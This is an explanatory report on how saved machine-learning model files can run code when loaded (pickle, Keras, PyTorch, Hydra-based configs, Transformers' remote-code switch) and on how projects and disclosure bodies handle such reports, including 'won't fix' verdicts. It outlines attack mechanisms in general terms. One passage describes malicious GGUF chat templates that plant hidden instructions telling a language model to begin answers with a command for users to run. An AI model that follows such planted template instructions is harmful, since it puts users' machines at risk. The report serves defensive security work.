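# Disclosure of code-execution flaws in machine-learning model loaders, and the "won't fix" decision

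## How loading a model can run code, and who handles a report of it

A model loader is library code that reads a saved machine-learning model from a file and rebuilds it. In several common file formats, rebuilding the model can run code that the file's maker put there, so opening a downloaded model may give its maker control of the computer. Researchers report this behaviour to the projects that write the loaders, usually in private at first. Some projects treat it as a vulnerability, fix the code and publish an advisory. Others answer that the loader works as designed and that users should open only files they trust, then close the report as "won't fix" without changing the code. The parties may also disagree about whether the behaviour should receive a CVE identifier, the public catalogue number for a vulnerability. Much of the public argument has concerned two loading options meant to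 stop code in model files from running: `safe_mode` in Keras and `weights_only` in PyTorch.

### What a saved model contains

A trained model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers adjusted during training and stored in arrays called tensors. To run the model, a program also needs its architecture, meaning the layers of computation and the links between them. Continuing the training requires the training settings too. Saving a model turns these objects into bytes (serialization), and loading it turns the bytes back into objects (deserialization).

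The difficulty comes from the parts of a model that are not numbers. A format that can restore more kinds of model must also be able to restore more kinds of behaviour. For example, if a researcher writes a custom layer with her own formula, the file must either contain the formula's code or name a function for the loader to find. Keras offers Lambda layers, which wrap arbitrary Python expressions, and a saved Lambda layer can contain Python bytecode, the compiled form of a program.

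### A pickle load, step by step

Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, goes furthest in this direction. A pickle file is a small program. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PICKLEBALL*, describe the interpreter that runs it, a simple virtual machine inside Python that keeps its working values on a stack:

1. The loader reads the file's instructions in order. Many only create plain values, such as a number or a true/false flag, and put them on the stack.
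2. An import instruction takes a name from the file, finds the Python class or function of that name, and puts it on the stack.
3. A call instruction runs that function with arguments from the stack and puts the result back.
4. When the instructions end, the loader returns whatever object lies on top of the stack. That object is the model.

Legitimate models need the second and third steps. In Kellas and colleagues' example, a tensor class registers a function that reads weights from disk, and the loader calls that function to restore the tensor. But the import instruction accepts nearly any name, including the name of a function that passes commands to the operating system. The call happens during loading, so inspecting the model afterward is too late to stop the code from running.

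Python's developers warn in its documentation that the pickle module "is not secure" and that people should unpickle only data they trust. Researchers have publicised the danger since 2011, but model makers have kept using pickle. Kellas and colleagues counted 16,661 repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month in March 2025 on the Hugging Face hub, the largest public site for sharing models. About 45% contained a pickle model, and 21% contained only pickle models. These pickle-only repositories drew more than 400 million downloads a month, and the figure was rising. This is partly habit, since PyTorch, the main framework for building models, saves in pickle. Some models also still can't be converted to other formats.

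### Whole models and weights, code and data

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) classifies model formats by how much the file holds and how it represents the model. A self-contained format stores everything that a single loading call needs to restore the model, whereas other formats store only weights (or only a configuration) and leave the user to supply the architecture. Code-based formats such as pickle serialize program objects directly, while data-based formats such as JSON describe the model's structure declaratively. The table shows the paper's classification of the main formats in five widely used frameworks.

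| Framework and setting | Representation | Contents | Code from the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keras, `safe_mode` on | Data (JSON) | Whole model | Loader blocks untrusted Lambda layers |
| Keras, `safe_mode` off | Data (JSON) with pickle | Whole model | Can run, by design |
| Keras, older HDF5 files | Data (HDF5) with pickle | Whole model | Can run, by design |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | Data (protocol buffers) | Whole model | Can run, by design |
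| PyTorch, `weights_only` off | Code (pickle) | Whole model | Can run, by design |
| PyTorch, `weights_only` on | Code (pickle) | Weights | Loader admits only a restricted set of types |
| scikit-learn, pickle family | Code | Whole model | Can run, by design |
| scikit-learn with Skops | Data (JSON) | Whole model | User must approve types outside a trusted list |
| scikit-learn with ONNX | Data (protocol buffers) | Whole model | File can use only a limited set of operations |
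| XGBoost, standard file | Data (JSON or UBJSON) | Model without some training settings | File stores none |
| XGBoost, pickle | Code | Whole model and settings | Can run, by design |

The two distinctions are independent. PyTorch's `weights_only` option still reads a pickle, but with an interpreter that refuses most imports. TensorFlow's SavedModel is nominally pure data, but it encodes a graph of operations that the framework will carry out, and TensorFlow's developers call it insecure for untrusted models. A weights-only file is the cautious choice as far as the file itself is concerned, but the user still has to get the architecture code from somewhere, and Digregorio and colleagues point out that code from an unverified source brings back the same risk.

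XGBoost models are easier to load safely than the others because they all share one fixed structure, which the library itself supplies. ONNX achieves a similar effect by limiting the operations a model can use, but as a result many scikit-learn models cannot be converted to it. Keras and Skops attempt the harder task of providing a self-contained file that can describe almost any model and still load safely. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown vulnerabilities in those two projects, each of which allowed an attacker to run arbitrary code.

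### How a JSON file can run code

JSON is plain text made of names, numbers, lists and nested records. It has no instruction for importing or calling anything, which made it an attractive replacement for pickle. Loading a JSON file is still dangerous if the loader reads a name from the file, looks it up among everything Python can import, and calls what it finds.

A Keras model file (`.keras`) is a ZIP archive containing a JSON file that identifies each layer by module and class name. Digregorio and colleagues found that when such a name resolved to an ordinary Python function, the loader made no further check. A file could therefore name a standard-library function that starts other programs in place of a layer, and pass it arguments through the links between layers. Keras ran the function while building the model.

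Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found the same pattern in libraries from NVIDIA (NeMo), Salesforce (Uni2TS) and a group at Apple and the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (FlexTok). All three used Hydra, a configuration library that Meta maintains. Hydra has a function that builds an object from a record in which one field names a class and others give its arguments. That field can also name anything else callable, including Python's built-in function for executing text as code. The three libraries passed metadata that came with the model to this function, apparently because their developers assumed the field would only name one of their own classes.

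Uni2TS is the most instructive of the three because it reads its weights only from safetensors files, which Hugging Face designed to hold weights and a little metadata but no code. An attacker could still run code by altering the small JSON configuration file beside the weights. Unit 42 counted more than a hundred Python libraries in use by Hugging Face models in October 2025, and almost 50 of them used Hydra in some way, though it did not say that all of these were vulnerable. The count suggests that much loading code lies outside the big frameworks, where a review of file formats alone would miss it.

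### The attacker, and how common malicious models are

In all these cases, the attacker supplies a file. Digregorio and colleagues assume that the attacker can create, alter and distribute models, but has no prior access to the victim's machine and cannot control the settings the victim uses to load the file. The attacker either uploads the file to a public hub, disguised as a legitimate model, or sends it directly, for example by email or cloud storage. Once the victim loads the file, the code in it has whatever access the loading program has.

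An automated system can also be the victim. According to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began when a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's processing machines by exploiting flaws in a dataset loader and in the handling of the dataset's configuration. A malicious model can run code by the same route. That month, Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reported three CVE identifiers for flaws in Diffusers, the company's library for image-generating models. The flaws let a malicious model repository run code on any machine that loaded it.

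The best recent count of malicious models comes from *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026), which loaded and ran models in isolated machines and recorded what each one did to the operating system. The study covered 145,000 models that users uploaded to Hugging Face (105,000), ModelScope and Kaggle between 25 March and 5 May 2026. The study found 41 malicious models, all in pickle or formats that can embed it. All 41 were on Hugging Face, about one in 2,600 of the uploads there.

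Most of the 41 look like the work of researchers testing scanners. Thirty-one have "bypass" or "poc" (proof of concept) in their names, and Ali and Case class only two as real-world malware. One of those two was presented as a Qwen2 language model, which would need some 300 megabytes of weights. Its weights file was about 10 kilobytes and opened a remote command line to a server on the internet. It had 108 downloads in three days before Ali and Case caught it, and none of the hub's scanners had flagged it. Their later scanning, up to 19 August, found 105 more malicious models, including two samples of real malware.

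These figures are undercounts to some degree, because the method detects only models that do visible harm on a Linux test machine. In a subset of 10,000 models, it caught five of the eight that manual inspection confirmed as malicious.

Counts of scanner alerts are much larger. By April 2025 the security company Protect AI had scanned 1.41 million Hugging Face repositories and reported 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. Such alerts are poor evidence of malice. When Ali and Case ran the existing scanners on the same 10,000 models, the tools together flagged 565, about seventy for every confirmed case. Attacks through model loading therefore seem rare relative to the number of uploads, though a single successful file can reach a hundred machines in days.

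Some malicious models do not exploit the loader, so a fix to its deserialization code would not stop them. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public Hugging Face model repositories on 26 November 2026, which found five such models with 2,428 downloads between them. They were in GGUF, a format for running language models on one's own computer, and carried the attack in the chat template, the text pattern that wraps each user message. The template added hidden instructions, such as to begin every answer with a command that the user might copy and run.

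### The parties to a report

The reporter is whoever finds the behaviour and tells the project about it. Reporters may be academics, like Digregorio and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano, or employees of security companies. Sometimes two reporters find the same flaw independently, as happened with one of the Keras reports.

Maintainers decide what goes into a project's code, so only they can issue an official fix. On GitHub, which hosts most of these projects, they can discuss a report with the person who submitted it in a private advisory, which they may publish later. The Skops maintainers worked this way with Digregorio and colleagues and released the fixes for two of the flaws in version 0.12.0.

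A large company often has a vendor security team that receives reports for many products. Google's Open Source Security Team does this for open-source projects with ties to Google, including Keras. Such a team can judge a report without controlling the code, and it may disagree with the maintainers.

A coordinator passes information between the people who report a flaw and the people who must fix it. The role matters most when one flaw affects several projects or when a maintainer does not reply. The coordinator can be a vendor's security team, as Google's is for Keras, or an outside body such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University.

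A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) Numbering Authority, or CNA, is an organisation that the CVE Program authorises to assign CVE identifiers and publish their records within a stated scope. An identifier lets people confirm that they are discussing the same flaw. Google was the CNA for the Keras flaws that Digregorio and colleagues reported, and GitHub was the CNA for the two Skops flaws fixed in version 0.12.0. Organisations called Roots and Top-Level Roots supervise CNAs, and the CVE Board is above them in the hierarchy. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) sets out the duties of CNAs, and its current version took effect on 25 August 2026.

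In coordinated disclosure, the reporter tells the project privately and waits to publish until a fix is ready or an agreed time has passed. The Hydra cases followed this process. Palo Alto Networks notified the affected vendors in April 2025. The FlexTok researchers changed their code in June, Salesforce deployed its fix on 31 July, and NVIDIA fixed NeMo in version 2.3.2. NVIDIA and Salesforce each issued a CVE identifier with a severity rating of High, and Unit 42 published its account after the fixes were released.

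## What counts as a security boundary, and how projects disclaim one

NVIDIA and Salesforce accepted the Hydra reports as vulnerabilities, while Python's developers only warn people about pickle, although in both cases opening a malicious file runs an attacker's code. The projects have led their users to expect different things. A security boundary is a line that a project promises an attacker cannot cross, so any way across it counts as a vulnerability. Hardening makes attacks harder, but the project doesn't promise that it will stop them. Maintainers who learn of a way around a hardening measure may well improve it, but they can also close the report as "won't fix" without breaking a promise.

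The same check, such as one that rejects suspicious names in a model file, may be a security boundary in one project and hardening in another, depending on what the maintainers have written about it. Their statements largely determine what happens to a report, but the organisations that assign CVE identifiers use the CVE Program's own definition of a vulnerability.

### Microsoft's criteria for Windows

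Microsoft put the distinction in writing for Windows in 2018, with a draft on 12 June and a first final version on 10 September. Microsoft (2018) said it wanted researchers and customers to know how it decides which reports lead to a security update. According to The Register's *Microsoft reveals which Windows bugs it might decide not to fix* (2018), under the draft Microsoft would ask whether a bug would "violate a promise made by a security boundary or a security feature" and whether it was severe enough. The current version replaces "promise" with "goal or intent". If the answer to both questions is yes, Microsoft intends to issue an update or guidance. Otherwise it considers the bug for a later version of Windows, though it can make exceptions.

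Microsoft defines a security boundary as a division that keeps programs and data with one level of trust apart from those with another, and it names ten such boundaries. The table gives examples from each part of the document.

| Category | Example | Microsoft's stated goal or reason | Fix by default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Kernel, the core of the operating system | An ordinary program cannot reach kernel code and data | Yes |
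| Boundary | Virtual machine | One guest machine cannot reach another's code and data | Yes |
| Security feature | BitLocker disk encryption | Nobody can obtain the encrypted data while the device is off | Yes |
| Non-boundary | Administrator to kernel | Administrators already control the device's security | No |
| Hardening ("defense in depth") | User Account Control | System-wide changes need an administrator's consent | No |
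| Hardening ("defense in depth") | Random placement of programs in memory | An attacker cannot predict the memory layout | No |

Microsoft does not count a component as a boundary unless it has explicitly named it as one, and it makes no promise about unnamed components. Microsoft's older article *Definition of a Security Vulnerability* applies the same rule to the prompt that asks an administrator to confirm an action. The prompt is not a boundary, so a way to bypass it is not a vulnerability.

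Microsoft does not promise to fix bypasses of its hardening features. It argues that a bypass alone poses no direct risk, because the attacker still needs a flaw in a real boundary or a trick such as social engineering. This reasoning applies poorly to model loaders. People routinely open strangers' files from public hubs, and a way around the loader's checks is then enough to run code. Microsoft still improves many of its hardening features from release to release, and it pays bounties to researchers who find ways around some of them.

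### Whole classes out of scope

Machine-learning projects make narrower statements than Microsoft's, though the broadest of them exclude untrusted models altogether. TensorFlow's current security policy has a section headed "TensorFlow models are programs", where the developers write that "using untrusted models or graphs is equivalent to running untrusted code". They advise people who must run such models to use a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to the rest of the machine. They recognise issues as vulnerabilities "only when they occur in scenarios that we outline as safe", and loading an untrusted model is not one of those scenarios. They therefore don't count a report that a SavedModel file can run code as a vulnerability, however well the reporter demonstrates it.

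TensorFlow does draw a security boundary against attackers who send data to a model that its operator trusts. Its policy lists PNG, BMP, GIF, WAV, CSV and a few other input formats as safe to accept from untrusted sources, so a PNG file that took over the machine would count as a vulnerability. Memory corruption in a TensorFlow operation counts only if an attacker can exploit it through a benign, production-grade model. The developers ask reporters to demonstrate this on a model published by Alphabet, Google's parent company.

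PyTorch's *Security Policy*, as shipped with version 2.6.0, has a similar section, "Using Pytorch Securely", which also says that models are programs. Its introduction states that "none of the topics under Using Pytorch Securely are considered vulnerabilities of Pytorch". This exclusion is wider than TensorFlow's because those topics include untrusted inputs as well as untrusted models, and the policy lists no safe formats.

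The exclusion also covers too much. In the same excluded section, PyTorch recommends loading files with `weights_only=True`, which it calls "secure to our knowledge". Read literally, the policy rules out any complaint about the option it recommends. In 2025, Ji'an Zhou found that a file could run code despite the option. The report relied on PyTorch's assurance that the option was safe, according to OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025), a record in a database of open-source vulnerabilities. PyTorch gave that assurance more weight than the exclusion and treated the flaw as a vulnerability.

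### Stated limits and reassuring names

A project can instead offer a protection and state its limits. PyTorch's current documentation, *Serialization semantics*, says that `weights_only=True` "narrows the surface of remote code execution attacks" but does not prevent denial of service and may not prevent memory corruption. PyTorch also added the option's limits to its security policy on 27 October 2025. Such wording is more honest than a blanket assurance, but it leaves open whether a flaw that falls under a stated limit still counts as a vulnerability. At least one memory-corruption flaw has been treated as a vulnerability. It is listed in the US National Vulnerability Database as *CVE-2026-24747*, and PyTorch fixed it in version 2.10.0.

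Other projects advertise a feature as safe. The documentation for Skops, a library for saving scikit-learn models, is titled "Secure persistence with skops" and says that the loader builds only objects trusted by default or by the user. The developers caution that the library may have unresolved security issues, but they have treated ways around this restriction as vulnerabilities and fixed all three that Digregorio and colleagues reported.

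Keras's `safe_mode` option reassures users mostly through its name. Digregorio and colleagues quote documentation saying that the option controls "whether to disallow unsafe lambda deserialization" and that, with it off, loading "has the potential to trigger arbitrary code execution". The documentation does not say that turning the option on prevents this, though users will naturally conclude that it does. Google's security team later declined to treat the option as a security boundary.

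### The opt-in switch

Hugging Face's Transformers library, which loads models from the company's hub, lets users decide whether to run a model's custom code. The library includes code for common architectures, but a model with a new design may need its own Python files. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found such custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. The number of new repositories with custom code rose from dozens a month in late 2022 to a peak of 4,898 in April 2025.

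To load a model that comes with its own modeling code, the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. Transformers then imports the modeling files, which run with the same access as any other program the user starts. Hugging Face's *Security Policy* tells users who do this to "always verify the content of the modeling files" and recommends specifying a fixed repository revision so that later changes aren't loaded unnoticed.

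With the switch on, the user has accepted the code, and a malicious file is not a flaw in Transformers. With the switch off, the user has refused it. The policy does not say in so many words that a refusal will always hold, but several recent advisories treat it as a promise:

- In Diffusers, code from a model repository could run even with the switch off. As GCVE's *PYSEC-2026-41* records, version 0.38.0 fixed this by moving the check to the one function through which all such code passes.
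- OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) concerns Transformers 5.2.0, in which a model's own configuration could override the user's choice. The record rates the flaw 7.7 out of 10 and describes the switch as "intended to prevent remote code execution".
- In Transformers versions before 5.3.0, a configuration field could point the library to an attacker's repository. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2289* calls this a bypass of the "security mechanism".

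The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) went further in its note *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (1 September 2026). In versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1, one loading function saved a repository's Python file to the user's disk before asking for consent, though it did not run the file without permission. CERT/CC still assessed this as a vulnerability, because it violated "the security contract" that the library's other loading functions enforced by checking first, and because a later load might run the saved file. CERT/CC thus inferred the promise from the library's usual behaviour, whereas Microsoft recognises only boundaries it has named. CERT/CC had notified Hugging Face on 4 August, but the company had made no statement by the time of the note. A later revision of the note lists release 5.17.0 and a code change as references from the company.

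### XGBoost: five reports and a security page

Aviral Srivastava, who audited XGBoost, says the library had no published security boundaries at the time. XGBoost makes predictions with large sets of decision trees, and banks and insurers use it to detect fraud and estimate risk. Srivastava's post *I Found 5 Security Vulnerabilities in XGBoost. Here's What Happened*, dated 29 March 2026 in the list on the author's blog, aviraxroot, describes five flaws in version 3.2.0. The table pairs each finding with the text that XGBoost later published.

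| Reported flaw | Source of the attack | Effect, according to Srivastava | XGBoost's published position |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost uses tree positions from the file without checking that they exist | Model file | Crashes, or silent reads of neighbouring memory | Full validation of model files is impractical |
| The reader for UBJSON, a binary form of JSON, trusts lengths given in the file | Model file | Crashes | Manipulated lengths are an example of unchecked input |
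| Two trees with the same number make the program free the same memory twice | Model file | Crash | Reports of "conflicting tree indices" acknowledged |
| Machines training a model together unpickle each other's messages | Network | Code execution | Users must secure the network |
| The coordinating server admits any machine that sends a fixed, public number | Network | Entry to the cluster, and then code execution | No authentication or encryption, for performance reasons |

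Srivastava emailed all five to the project's security address with working demonstrations and suggested fixes, and also submitted four of them through huntr, a bug-bounty platform. The maintainers replied that they had "decided not to address the suggestions you submitted", citing "Performance implications" and "Lack of developer resources" among their reasons. They patched none of the five and published a security page.

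That page, XGBoost's *Security disclosure*, confirms most of the story. It refers to "the reports we received" about altered JSON files and concedes that the project could check such files more strictly. It says it is "currently impractical for us to comprehensively validate all potential issues" in a model file, and tells users to rely on the operating system's protections and to test models in isolation first. The page does not name Srivastava or mention a lack of developers, so the wording of the private reply rests on Srivastava's account.

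The maintainers and Srivastava disagree about how serious the file flaws are. According to the page, most users should expect a possible crash but no security issue. But when Srivastava tried 200 positions just beyond the end of a valid tree, XGBoost read neighbouring memory every time without crashing, which could expose data. Srivastava did not show that a standard XGBoost file could run code, and the code execution in the reports relied on pickle.

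The performance argument is also stronger for some flaws than for others. Encrypting traffic between machines slows training. Checking every tree position during every prediction would slow predictions, but the positions in a saved tree are fixed, so the loader could check them once, when it reads the file. The shortage of developers is a more convincing reason for leaving that check out.

Srivastava expects the page to act as a "doc-shield" that lets the project reject future reports of the same behaviour by pointing to its documentation, but still considers it an improvement. Before the page existed, a developer who let customers upload XGBoost models had no way to know that the maintainers did not consider this safe.

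### The case for disclaiming

Much of the case for disclaiming a security boundary rests on how Python works. Code inside a Python program can reach almost everything the program can, because objects hold links to other objects, and following those links can lead to functions that open files or run commands. One of the Skops flaws let a file start from a harmless, approved object and step through its attributes to Python's built-in functions. Google's security team told Digregorio and colleagues that "a truly safe_mode in Python for this isn't really possible".

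The argument that models are programs is a good one for formats that must be able to describe arbitrary behaviour, such as TensorFlow graphs. It is much weaker for formats that hold only numbers and a fixed structure, such as XGBoost's decision-tree files. XGBoost's file-loading flaws are missing checks in ordinary C++ code, which programmers have long known how to fix, and nothing about Python makes them unavoidable.

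Defenders of disclaimers can also argue that some projects have too few maintainers to promise a security boundary, since they would have to respond to every new way of bypassing it. XGBoost offers support only on a "best effort" basis, and its maintainers may reasonably prefer to spend their time on other work. The argument is weaker for projects backed by a large company. TensorFlow directs reports to Google's bug-reporting form, and PyTorch's policy refers reporters to Facebook's disclosure rules. A lack of time explains why a flaw remains unfixed, but it isn't a reason to deny that the flaw exists. A short-staffed project could acknowledge the vulnerability and invite others to send a patch.

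The remaining argument is that a false promise of security is worse than none, because people who feel protected take more risks. Digregorio and colleagues tested part of this in a survey of 53 people who had loaded or shared models. They showed each person two short Keras scripts that differed only in whether `safe_mode` was on. With the option on, average comfort rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10, and the number of people worried about code execution fell from 44 to 8. The researchers already knew several ways to bypass it.

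The survey was small, and it measured how comfortable people felt, not which files they would open. Some of the extra comfort was justified, since `safe_mode` does block some attacks. The survey is good evidence that people overestimate the option, but it does not show that they would be safer without it. Instead of removing the option, a project can follow Microsoft's approach to hardening and keep improving the protection while saying plainly that it is not a guarantee.

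### The case against

Critics can use the same survey to argue that if a name makes most users believe they are protected, the project has in effect made a promise, and a sentence in a separate policy file does not withdraw it. The user sees `safe_mode=True` when loading a model and may never open SECURITY.md. Digregorio and colleagues recommend that projects match such labels to the protection they provide. This takes little work compared with building a sandbox, although renaming an option can break programs that use it.

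How much reassurance users take from an option's name is harder to determine. In the survey, comfort rose only from 5.9 to 7.0 for PyTorch's `weights_only`, a name that describes the file's contents and doesn't mention safety. The more modest name may explain the small rise, but the researchers had also told participants that they would need to get the model's code separately, which could have worried them for a different reason. Defaults also seem to matter, because turning a protection on for everyone implies that the ordinary way of loading a file is the safe way, though this is an inference, since the survey did not test defaults.

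The other objection is that declaring untrusted models out of scope leaves each user to inspect files or build a sandbox, including users who have never seen the declaration. Siddiq and colleagues read more than 600 developer discussions about `trust_remote_code` and the equivalent PyTorch Hub option, and found persistent confusion about what running remote code implies. They selected discussions about these options, so the result does not show how common the confusion is among all users.

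The advice is also hard to follow, because few people can judge whether several files of unfamiliar modelling code are safe, and automatic tools do not help much. When Siddiq and colleagues ran a malware-signature scanner on the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, it flagged 7% of them, but more than four-fifths of the matches were for the signature of a 3D-graphics file format, which does not indicate malware.

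A fix in the library spares users this work, which is a strong reason for maintainers to fix what they can. But not everyone gets the fix. After Keras released version 3.9.0 with important security fixes, Digregorio and colleagues found that people were still downloading some versions from 2023 more often than most of the newer ones. And if a format has to carry code, no fix will make a stranger's file safe to open. Users then have to protect themselves whatever the policy says, and the project can only make sure they know about the risk before they load the file.

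### Questions to put to a loader

A reader who wants to know what a loader protects against can ask four questions.

1. What does the project promise? A useful promise names something an attacker cannot do, such as run code from the file. "Safe" and "secure" do not specify anything by themselves.
2. Where does it make the promise? The security policy, the documentation of the loading function and the name of the option may disagree, as PyTorch's policy did even within a single section. The maintainers may later rely on the narrowest version.
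3. Does the protection apply by default? PyTorch has used `weights_only=True` by default since version 2.6, but not when a program supplies its own pickle module. A setting in the user's environment can also switch the default off.
4. What are the exceptions? They may include older file formats, crashes, or other functions that open the same file. Before version 0.13.0, for example, the Skops function that writes a model's description page would load a file with no restrictions if it was not in the Skops format, and gave the user no warning.

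## What happens to a private report before a verdict

A researcher who finds a way past a loader's protections must first decide where to send the report. The choice affects who reads and judges it and how long it stays private. A project's security policy usually names one channel, but researchers can also report through outside bodies, which set their own deadlines.

### Reporting to the project or its vendor

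On GitHub, maintainers can turn on private reporting for a repository, which lets anyone send them a report through a form. By default the form requires a summary, details, a proof of concept and a statement of the impact, according to GitHub's *Privately reporting a security vulnerability*. If the project has a security policy, GitHub displays it above the form, so before submitting, the reporter can check whether the project excludes untrusted models.

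On GitHub, the report becomes a private advisory with the status "Triage". GitHub's *Managing privately reported security vulnerabilities* explains that administrators and security managers are notified only if their settings allow it, so a report can go unread. Maintainers can accept the report as a draft advisory, ask questions or close it. The reporter sees the discussion, except for comments the maintainers mark as confidential. If the maintainers accept the report, both sides can work on a fix in a private copy of the code. GitHub advises maintainers to explain a refusal where possible, but sets no deadline for deciding. Maintainers can request a CVE identifier through the same advisory page, as EEF, a foundation that supports the Erlang programming language, tells its projects.

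Large vendors often have their own reporting form. In Google's reward programme for its open-source software, Google staff see the report first and a panel decides what to pay. Under the September 2025 rules, a product vulnerability earned $500 to $7,500 in a flagship project and $101 to $3,133.70 in a standard one. The rules set no date for a decision or for publication. As a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), Google can also assign the CVE identifier for projects within its scope, so it may both judge a report and control the first route to an identifier.

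Google generally doesn't pay for flaws caused by how other software uses its libraries. Its example is a program that passes unchecked input to a function whose documentation requires checked input. A reporter who shows that a model file can run code may therefore be told that the mistake was loading the file.

### Reporting through an outside body

Many reports about model loaders used to go through the bounty platform Huntr. Only the reporter, the maintainers and Huntr's administrators could see a new report, according to Huntr's *Participation Guidelines*. The maintainers judged it first. If they didn't respond, Huntr's staff decided within 45 days. Huntr published reports 90 days after submission unless the maintainers obtained an extension, and valid reports could receive a CVE identifier. Huntr usually respected a maintainer's wish not to have one, but reserved the right to overrule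 this if a flaw put many users at significant risk.

Huntr's staff usually applied the label "informational", meaning that no vulnerability needed fixing, to reports that a local library would load pickle files. They made an exception for libraries with a built-in server that let strangers upload such files.

Huntr stopped accepting reports about open-source projects on 30 June 2026 and locked the remaining ones on 31 July. Reports that it had not finished processing stay private, and the people who submitted them will get no bounty. Huntr still accepts reports of flaws in model file formats through a separate programme, and aims to review them within 45 days. Huntr's *New top bounty* offers up to $1,500 for flaws in pickle files and $3,000 for other formats, but does not commit Huntr to a CVE identifier or a publication date.

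The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), run by the security company Trend Micro, buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, according to TechTarget. ZDI decides when to publish. Under its *Disclosure Policy*, a vendor has five business days to acknowledge the first message and another five to answer a second, after which ZDI may try an intermediary. If these attempts fail, ZDI may publish 15 business days after the first contact. A vendor that replies gets 120 days to fix the flaw, and ZDI rarely extends this. If an earlier patch was faulty, the vendor gets only 30, 60 or 90 days, depending on the severity and the risk of attack.

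If a vendor does not want to fix a flaw, ZDI promises to disclose it anyway, in an advisory with a summary of their correspondence. ZDI has a commercial interest in finding flaws, since Trend Micro's customers may receive protection against them as soon as ZDI tells the vendor.

CERT/CC has the shortest standard deadline for a fix. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch exists, though it may publish earlier or later. It forwards the report to the affected vendors, who can read and answer it in VINCE, an online system. CERT/CC also publishes statements from vendors that disagree with its assessment. It lets a vendor that is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) assign the CVE identifier first, but will assign one itself if the vendor declines.

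CERT/CC usually replies to a request within 24 to 48 hours, but it warns reporters that it often declines reports with low severity scores or no strong evidence. It also generally turns away people who want only a CVE identifier or only publication.

### Keras, July to October 2025

A report can lead to a quick fix and still end without coordinated disclosure. This happened to HiddenLayer, a company that specialises in the security of AI systems, when it reported a flaw in Keras 3.11.0 to 3.11.2. Keras has a layer that wraps a PyTorch module, and the loader passed the data for that layer to PyTorch's unrestricted pickle loading. A model file could therefore run code even with `safe_mode` on. HiddenLayer's *Unsafe deserialization function leads to code execution when loading a Keras model* (2025) rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10 and gives these dates:

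| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 July | HiddenLayer reports the flaw by the process in Keras's SECURITY.md |
| 1 August | The vendor acknowledges the report |
| 13 August | The vendor publishes a fix, and HiddenLayer asks about a coordinated release |
| 25 August | The vendor gives permission for a CVE identifier |
| 25 September | HiddenLayer records that it has had no response on coordinated disclosure |
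| 17 October | HiddenLayer publishes its advisory |

The fix took two weeks, well within every deadline above. HiddenLayer's advisory followed 65 days later. During that time, anyone who read the code change could work out what had been wrong, but ordinary users did not have HiddenLayer's explanation of why they should upgrade. Private coordination protects users mainly until a fix becomes public, after which delaying the advisory mostly helps attackers who study code changes.

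The timeline is HiddenLayer's account and does not explain the vendor's silence. HiddenLayer could have published sooner because the fix was already out, but it waited 79 days in all. Huntr would have published after 90 days.

### The possible verdicts

A report can end in seven ways. They differ in what happens to the code and in how much users can find out.

| Verdict | The code | What users can learn |
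|---|---|---|
| Fixed with an advisory | Maintainers change it | Which versions are affected and which release to install |
| Fixed silently | Maintainers change it | Only the change itself, with no security warning |
| Documentation changed | Stays the same | A new warning, such as XGBoost's security page |
| Duplicate | Depends on an earlier report | Nothing until someone publishes the earlier report |
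| Out of scope | Usually stays the same | Nothing, unless the reporter publishes |
| Won't fix | Stays the same | Nothing, unless the reporter publishes |
| No answer | May or may not change | Nothing, unless the reporter publishes |

Few projects use the exact words "won't fix". On bounty platforms, "informative" often means that the behaviour is real but the project will not treat it as a vulnerability. Maintainers may also move a report out of the private channel. GitHub's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) for open source projects* (2022) tells reporters that a team which sees no security threat may ask them to resubmit the problem as a public issue.

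An "out of scope" answer may only mean that a bounty programme won't pay for the report. The security team might still accept it.

### Refusals that ZDI published

A flaw in Accelerate, a Hugging Face library for training models on several processors, let a malicious checkpoint (a saved state of a model) run code when the library read it. *(0Day) Hugging Face Accelerate Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), from the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), records that ZDI reported the flaw to a bounty programme on 3 September 2025 and that the programme rejected the report as out of scope eight days later. ZDI replied that it wanted no reward and asked when a fix would come. It emailed Hugging Face's security team the next day.

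ZDI says that on 14 October Hugging Face "confirmed that no changes will be made" and marked the report as informative. ZDI published the unfixed flaw on 18 December. The flaw has a CVE identifier, CVE-2025-14925, which appears in a summary of the Accelerate advisory.

ZDI has published similar advisories for Transformers. The table gives the answers that ZDI recorded for six of them.

| Affected part of Transformers | Reported | Recorded answer | Published |
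|---|---|---|---|
| Trax model | 13 September 2024 | Rejected after a month | 19 November 2024 |
| Perceiver model | 16 October 2024 | Duplicate, after one day | 18 December 2025 |
| Transformer-XL model | 4 November 2024 | Rejected after six weeks | 18 December 2025 |
| megatron_gpt2 | 3 September 2025 | Out of scope, then no changes | 18 December 2025 |
| SEW conversion function | 14 October 2025 | Rejected after four weeks | 18 December 2025 |
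| GLM4 weights | 9 December 2025 | Out of scope, then duplicate | 18 December 2025 |

The time from report to publication ranged from nine days to fourteen months. ZDI's 120-day deadline is therefore a poor guide to when it will publish after a vendor refuses to fix a flaw, because ZDI then has no patch to wait for and can publish when it likes.

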